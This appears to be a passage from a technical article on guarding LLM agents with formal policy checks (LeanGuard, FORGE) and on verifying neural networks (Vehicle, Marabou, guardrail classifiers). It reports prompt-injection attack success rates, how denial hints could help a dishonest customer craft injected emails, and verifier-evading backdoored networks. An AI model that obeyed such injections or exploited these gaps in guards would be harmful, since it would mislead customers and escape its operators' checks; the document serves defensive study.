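In some of the disagreements, the judge lacked evidence. For example, LeanGuard allowed agents to activate roaming when the records showed that the phone was abroad, but the judge had only the conversation. In others, LeanGuard's own evidence was wrong. The benchmark has no confirmation screen, so another model simulated one from the dialogue, and it sometimes recorded an approval that left out a limit the customer had set. LeanGuard therefore treated a model's reading of text as a trusted fact, which is the weakness it was meant to remove. The 5.6% figure is also rough because the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was one of the models under test.

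LeanGuard also slightly reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 72.7% to 68.9% when a blocked call returned only a denial. When the denial also identified the failed rule and gave a hint, the agents completed 70.9%, which is not significantly below the rate without LeanGuard. Nearly all the loss was in the retail tasks, perhaps partly because one coded retail rule is stricter than the original policy.

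Such hints help honest agents, and they are fairly safe as long as the facts come from records, because a customer who learns that the airline has no record of a cancellation can't create one. If a model reads the facts from email, a dishonest customer can use the same hint to work out which sentence to add to the email.

The second experiment used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in simulated applications. In a direct attack the user gives the harmful instruction, while in an indirect one it reaches the agent through data. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the five models.

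| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Indirect attacks | 22.3 | 3.8 |
| Legitimate tasks | 53.1 | 12.5 |

The loss of legitimate tasks comes from the permissions in the experiment. The agents could read the customer's records and public data, but had no permission to change anything and no way to get it, so they couldn't book a trip or place a trade, no matter who asked. Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents completed only without LeanGuard, 810 first failed because the agent lacked permission to write. Another 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard had refused to register the patient, so the agent couldn't continue.

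The low attack rates therefore overstate how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that has to do such work. An airline could prevent every improper refund by removing the assistant's refund tool, but the assistant could then no longer issue proper refunds. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because the legitimate ones rarely require changes. On the telecom tasks, the direct attack rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while completion of legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

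In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, it allowed no tool call that changed data. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, an invented company policy or a manipulated diagnosis. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. The wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was also only text, so a guard on tool calls would not have stopped it.

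### Tracing where a value came from

A guard can check where the details of each change came from instead of forbidding all changes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that does this with rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and links two events if one may have influenced the other. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates the rules using this graph, facts about the action and the user's identity. For example, a rule can block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, even if several steps lie in between.

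FORGE's guarantee depends on much the same assumptions as LeanGuard's. One difference is that Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If a rule blocks cancellations after departure and the records don't show the departure, the rule won't apply.

Tracing where individual values came from can greatly reduce how much a guard interferes with an agent's legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, using GPT-4o, a fairly old model. The stricter policy blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The finer one permits an action if the user asked for that kind of action and its target comes from the user's request or another trusted source. In all three settings below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

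| | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Legitimate tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 14.1 | 83.7 |
| Block after any untrusted content | 0.6 | 33.2 |
| Check the source of each value | 0.9 | 62.5 |

The finer policy nearly doubled the share of completed tasks while giving about the same protection. The 0.9% includes attempts that FORGE blocked, because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful as soon as the agent tries them. Without those attempts, the rate is 0.2%. In all the remaining cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer.

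The airline could apply the same idea to a refund's destination. If a rule requires the money to go to the card in the booking record, an injected email can't redirect it, and the assistant can still read the email and pay the refund.

On τ²-bench, FORGE raised task completion from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline requests and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. Its agents were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are much stronger than the Qwen models in the LeanGuard experiment and may make better use of the explanation that comes with a denial. However, Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

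The retail rules mostly take their facts from the state of the order, but several airline rules rely on the conversation. Under the airline policy, a customer may cancel if the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is less than 24 hours old, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason for cancelling. The reservation contains most of these facts, but the reason comes from the customer's messages, as does the confirmation that every change requires. FORGE accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and does not tie it to a particular reservation, so a yes to one change could count for another. LeanGuard's single-use confirmations avoid this if a real screen collects them.

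A FORGE rule can also call a language model. In a demonstration with a personal assistant, one rule used a model to check whether a reply to a manager revealed why the user was unavailable. The model detected a mention of a medical appointment, FORGE blocked the reply, and the assistant produced a version that gave only times. Another rule, which was deterministic, released project data to a client only if the event graph contained a vice-president's approval. The rule about reasons is probabilistic because it depends on the model's judgement, and a cleverly worded reply could get past it. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a single miss would be a breach of privacy.

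### When a missed phrase meets a wrong rule

Palumbo and colleagues also translated the airline policy into Datalog automatically. They checked that every written requirement had at least one rule (coverage) and that every rule followed from a written requirement (faithfulness), using a model to test faithfulness by back-translation. They then recorded an agent's decisions on ten tasks and revised the rules until they gave the same results as a judge model on all of them.

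The translation was repeated five times, and each version was tested on three new tasks, with five runs per task. The agents succeeded in every run under a hand-written policy and in 67% to 100% of runs under the translated ones. Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, in which FORGE blocked a legitimate cancellation.

The main cause was a faulty translation of the policy into rules, which required an acceptable reason for every cancellation. In the original policy, the customer's reason matters only if travel insurance is the basis for the cancellation. The component that looks for reasons in the conversation then failed to recognise this customer's phrasing. It made the same mistake under the hand-written policy, but the mistake did no harm there because the customer qualified on other grounds.

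The judge had not exposed the faulty rule because the recorded decisions included only three attempted cancellations, and the judge labeled all three as violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched those labels. Before the airline deploys its refund rule, it should therefore also test the rule on requests that qualify for a refund, including some that qualify on only one ground and some in which the customer never uses the word "cancelled".

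## What can be proved about a system that is partly neural

A test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, while a proof can cover every case. LeanGuard's theorem covers every case for the coded rules, but it takes the facts as given. If a model reads the customer's email to find out whether the airline cancelled the flight, a proof about the whole refund system would have to cover the model too.

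Programs called verifiers can prove statements about all of a neural network's possible inputs. A network receives and returns vectors (lists of numbers), so these statements are about vectors, but people state their requirements in terms of cars, patients or refunds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch the embedding gap.

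### The chain of proof

Cordeiro and colleagues write a partly neural system as

*s*(*u* ∘ *f* ∘ *e*)

Here *f* is the network and *s* is the ordinary program around it. The function *e* turns a real object into a vector, and *u* turns the network's output into something the program can use. The symbol ∘ means the functions run in sequence, starting with *e*. In a refund system, *e* would turn the email into numbers, *f* would compute a score, *u* would turn the score into "cancelled" or "not cancelled", and *s* would decide whether to pay.

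The proof that the system meets its requirement Ψ has three steps:

1. Ξ(*f*). The network has some property Ξ, which is about vectors.
2. For every *g*, Ξ(*g*) ⇒ Φ(*u* ∘ *g* ∘ *e*). Any network with property Ξ, once wrapped in *e* and *u*, has a property Φ, which is about real objects.
3. For every *h*, Φ(*h*) ⇒ Ψ(*s*(*h*)). The whole program meets its requirement if the component inside it has property Φ.

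*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of a car on a straight road, six metres wide, in a cross-wind. At each time step, a controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement Ψ is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

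Step 3 needs no network. Daggitt and colleagues prove it for any controller with the following property Φ. If the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y* are both between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, then

−1.25 < controller(*x*, *y*) + 2*x* − *y* < 1.25

The network takes inputs between 0 and 1, so *e* rescales each reading to (*x* + 4)/8. A reading of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375, and 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. The function *u* leaves the output unchanged.

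### A scaling error

Suppose training produces a very simple network, *f*(*a*, *b*) = 4 − 16*a* + 8*b*. In terms of the rescaled readings *a* and *b*, the property Ξ is that

−1.25 < *f*(*a*, *b*) + 16*a* − 8*b* − 4 < 1.25

for all *a* and *b* between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The expression in the middle is always exactly 0, so a verifier can easily prove Ξ.

Now suppose the car's software rescales the readings with (*x* + 8)/16, perhaps because somebody copied the formula from a sensor with twice the range. The inputs still fall within the range the proof covers, and the network behaves as the verifier proved, but it reacts as if the car were half as far from the centre as it is.

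| Both readings are 3 metres | Correct scaling | Wrong scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 0.875 | 0.6875 |
| Change in velocity | −3 | −1.5 |
| Change in velocity + 2*x* − *y* | 0 | 1.5 |

The last figure is above 1.25, so the controller lacks property Φ and step 2 fails. In the model, each step adds the car's velocity and the wind speed to its position, and then the controller adjusts the velocity. Suppose the car starts at rest on the centre line with no wind and a perfect sensor. Over the next seven steps, the wind speed changes by −1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, all within the permitted limit. With the correct scaling, the car stays within a metre of the centre. With the wrong scaling, its positions are −1, −2, −2.5, −1.5, 0.75, 2.5 and 3.125 metres, so it is off the road at the seventh step.

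Steps 1 and 3 can also fail. In step 1, most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work that found inputs for which a rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved for the exact network. Other researchers built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Step 3 depends on the model of the world, so the theorem does not cover a gust that shifts the wind speed by 2.

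Step 2 can also cause false alarms. If *e* encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, verifiers usually check all the values in between too, because treating 0 and 1 as separate cases quickly requires too much computation. A verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, which corresponds to no real input. Proofs remain valid, though, since a proof for the whole range also covers 0 and 1.

### What Vehicle automates

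Vehicle is a language for writing the property Φ in real units, together with the formula for *e*. Its compiler then produces three things:

- a loss function, which measures how badly a network violates the property, for use in training
- queries for the verifier Marabou, in which 3.25 metres has become 0.90625
- a statement of the property for a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs and in which the developer proves step 3

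Without such a tool, developers write the property three times by hand and trust that all three versions mean the same thing. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the loss function and the queries mean the same thing, but have not proved this for the theorem-prover version. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so that the proof stops working if somebody retrains the network.

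Vehicle would catch the scaling error if the developer specified the formula that the car uses. With (*x* + 8)/16 in the specification, Marabou would search between 0.296875 and 0.703125 and could report the case in which both readings are 3 metres. But if the specification contains (*x* + 4)/8 while the car's software uses (*x* + 8)/16, the proof succeeds but does not apply to the actual car. Someone still has to check that the specification and the software use the same *e*.

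One way to do this is to take the scaling from a shared file. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Vehicle for a network that chooses antibiotic doses, and its specification loads the scaling constants computed from the training data. The network has five inputs, including the drug's concentration in the blood, and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, for a total of about 9,000 parameters. Marabou checks that a single dose cannot push the concentration over the safe limit. A proof in the theorem prover Rocq then extends this result to any number of doses.

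What this result guarantees depends on the theorem's exact statement. The theorem's "total concentration" adds up only the doses that the controller has given, so it leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. The network's property looks strong enough to cover that amount as well, but the theorem would have to be restated to include it. The theorem also rules out only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

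In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) connect Vehicle to four theorem provers and prove the car's safety in each. They acknowledge that anyone who relies on such a proof must also trust the Vehicle compiler.

### Code that carries its proof

The proof also depends on Marabou being correct. The theorem prover takes the result of step 1 as an assumption, without any evidence that it could check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) proposes to remove such gaps. The name extends "proof-carrying code", a 1990s term for methods that keep a program and its proof together so that they always match. In the neural version, developers would write *s*(*u* ∘ *f* ∘ *e*) and complete all three steps in one consistent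 environment.

The main addition to Vehicle would be proof certificates. A modern verifier is too complicated to prove correct, but it can output evidence that a much simpler program can check. Marabou's evidence relies on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. For example, *x* ≥ 3 and −*x* ≥ −2 add up to 0 ≥ 1. Finding the right multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Marabou splits a network into many cases, so the certificate is a tree with such a contradiction at the end of each branch.

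The first checker for these certificates used rounded arithmetic and had not been proved correct. Researchers have since built one in the theorem prover Imandra that uses exact arithmetic and has been proved correct. The new checker is slower because of the exact arithmetic, and Vehicle doesn't use it yet.

### Why text is harder

For the car, *e* is a one-line formula and Φ is an inequality in metres. For the refund system, Φ would have to begin "for every email that states that the airline cancelled the flight". Nobody has a formula for that set of emails, and an airline that had one could use it in place of the network. Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle is not easy to apply to language.

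Researchers therefore prove properties of a region of vector space instead, usually the region around one sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe two problems with this. Nearly all the vectors in such a region correspond to no sentence, so a proof may cover infinitely many vectors but hardly any text that a customer could write. The region can also contain sentences with different meanings. In their example, a chatbot must recognise when users ask whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If both sentences fall within the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets one of them wrong.

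A smaller region is easier to verify but contains fewer unseen paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues get a better compromise by drawing a box around several paraphrases of a sentence and rotating the box to fit them more closely. The network they verify has only about 10,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the separate language model (*e* in this system) that produces its input vectors.

A survey of earlier work shows that the guarantees weaken quickly as networks grow. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.

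| Guarantee | What may vary | Type of network | Parameters, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Vectors in a box around paraphrases | Small classifier on top of a language model | 10,000 |
| Certain | Words or characters | Older types of text network | 100,000 |
| Certain | Vectors within a fixed distance | Transformer | 1 million |
| Probabilistic | Words or characters | Transformer | 100 million to 1 billion |

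The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, with 20 billion parameters, is about 20 times as large as the largest network in the table and 20,000 times as large as the largest whose guarantee is certain. Many of the methods that give certain guarantees calculate a range of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer. The ranges widen from layer to layer, and in networks with more than about ten layers the simplest of these methods can no longer prove anything useful. The survey dates from 2024, and newer work such as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) may have moved these limits.

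Probabilistic methods avoid the problem by classifying many randomly altered copies of a text and taking a vote. *CluCERT* (2025) derives a bound for attackers who replace words. Each copy is based on a random selection of *s* of the text's *n* words. If the attacker has replaced at most *d* words, the chance that a selection avoids all of them is at least

C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. For a 50-word email, selections of five words and two replaced words, this is 80.8%. The attacker can therefore change at most 19.2% of the votes, and a yes-or-no verdict that had 70% of them stands. The guarantee is probabilistic because the system estimates the shares from a sample.

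This bound holds for any words the attacker chooses, which is a drawback for a system that extracts facts. "The airline did not cancel my flight" and "The airline did unexpectedly cancel my flight" differ in one word but have opposite meanings, so a certificate that no single-word replacement can change the verdict would guarantee a mistake on one of them. Limiting replacements to similar words helps, but Casadio and colleagues point out that even changing "good" to "best" can alter what follows from a sentence.

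### A proof about the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply verification to guardrail classifiers with up to 8 billion parameters, but only to the final layer. By then, the classifier has condensed the text into a single vector **x**. The last layer computes *z* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b* and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with *z*. The researchers draw a box around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts, with limits *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ in each direction. The lowest value of *z* in the box is

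*z*(min) = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If even this value is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box. This check takes one pass over the classifier's weights, however large the rest of the network is.

None of the three classifiers passed, whether with one box or several smaller ones. The researchers conclude that all three have provable "safety holes". But some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains those texts cannot pass, and an ordinary test would have found the same errors.

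The boxes also represented toxicity poorly. The box for the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, contained only 23% of held-out toxic texts. Yet in a test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts, this classifier flagged all the toxic texts and only three of the harmless ones.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The result was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older language model. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but also raised its false alarms from six to 59 of the 100 harmless texts. These percentages would equal the share of toxic messages that the classifier catches only if real messages followed the fitted distributions.

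### Letting a second network define the requirement

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a way to state requirements that nobody can write as a formula. Their example is a car that must brake when its camera shows a stop sign. Since nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, they train a second network *g*, the specification network, to recognise one. The requirement becomes

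if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

A verifier can check this statement because it concerns the inputs and outputs of two networks. A second network can learn what realistic inputs look like, so that the verifier ignores meaningless ones.

The experiments used tiny images and networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons. One property was that *f* assigns an image to a class whenever *g* does. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. It refuted the other two properties in every case, including the claim that two networks with different architectures give nearly the same outputs.

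Even with the proof, *f* can be trusted only as far as *g*. Suppose the airline trained a specification network to recognise emails that report a cancellation, and proved that its fact extractor always agrees with it. If the specification network treats a nine-hour delay as a cancellation, the proof guarantees that the extractor does too. The stop-sign requirement also holds trivially if *g* never outputs "yes", so somebody has to test *g* separately. Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data and preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks. Many organisations could then at least share the work of testing one network thoroughly.

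### Requirements that don't depend on the network

The airline can prove more by choosing requirements for which the network's answer doesn't matter. If *s*(*h*) meets a requirement for every *h*, step 3 needs no property Φ, and the airline can skip steps 1 and 2. For example, it could prove that its program never refunds more than the ticket price, never refunds the same ticket twice and sends money only to the card in the booking record. These proofs hold whatever answer the network gives about an email, provided that the records are right and every payment goes through the program.

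Daggitt and colleagues consider this kind of design one of the field's main challenges. Developers have to build the system so that its critical properties can be proved, and leave less critical goals to the network. For refunds, the program can look up the cancellation in the flight records, and the model can word the reply. This division isn't possible for rules that depend on a judgement, such as a ban on messages meant to cause harm.
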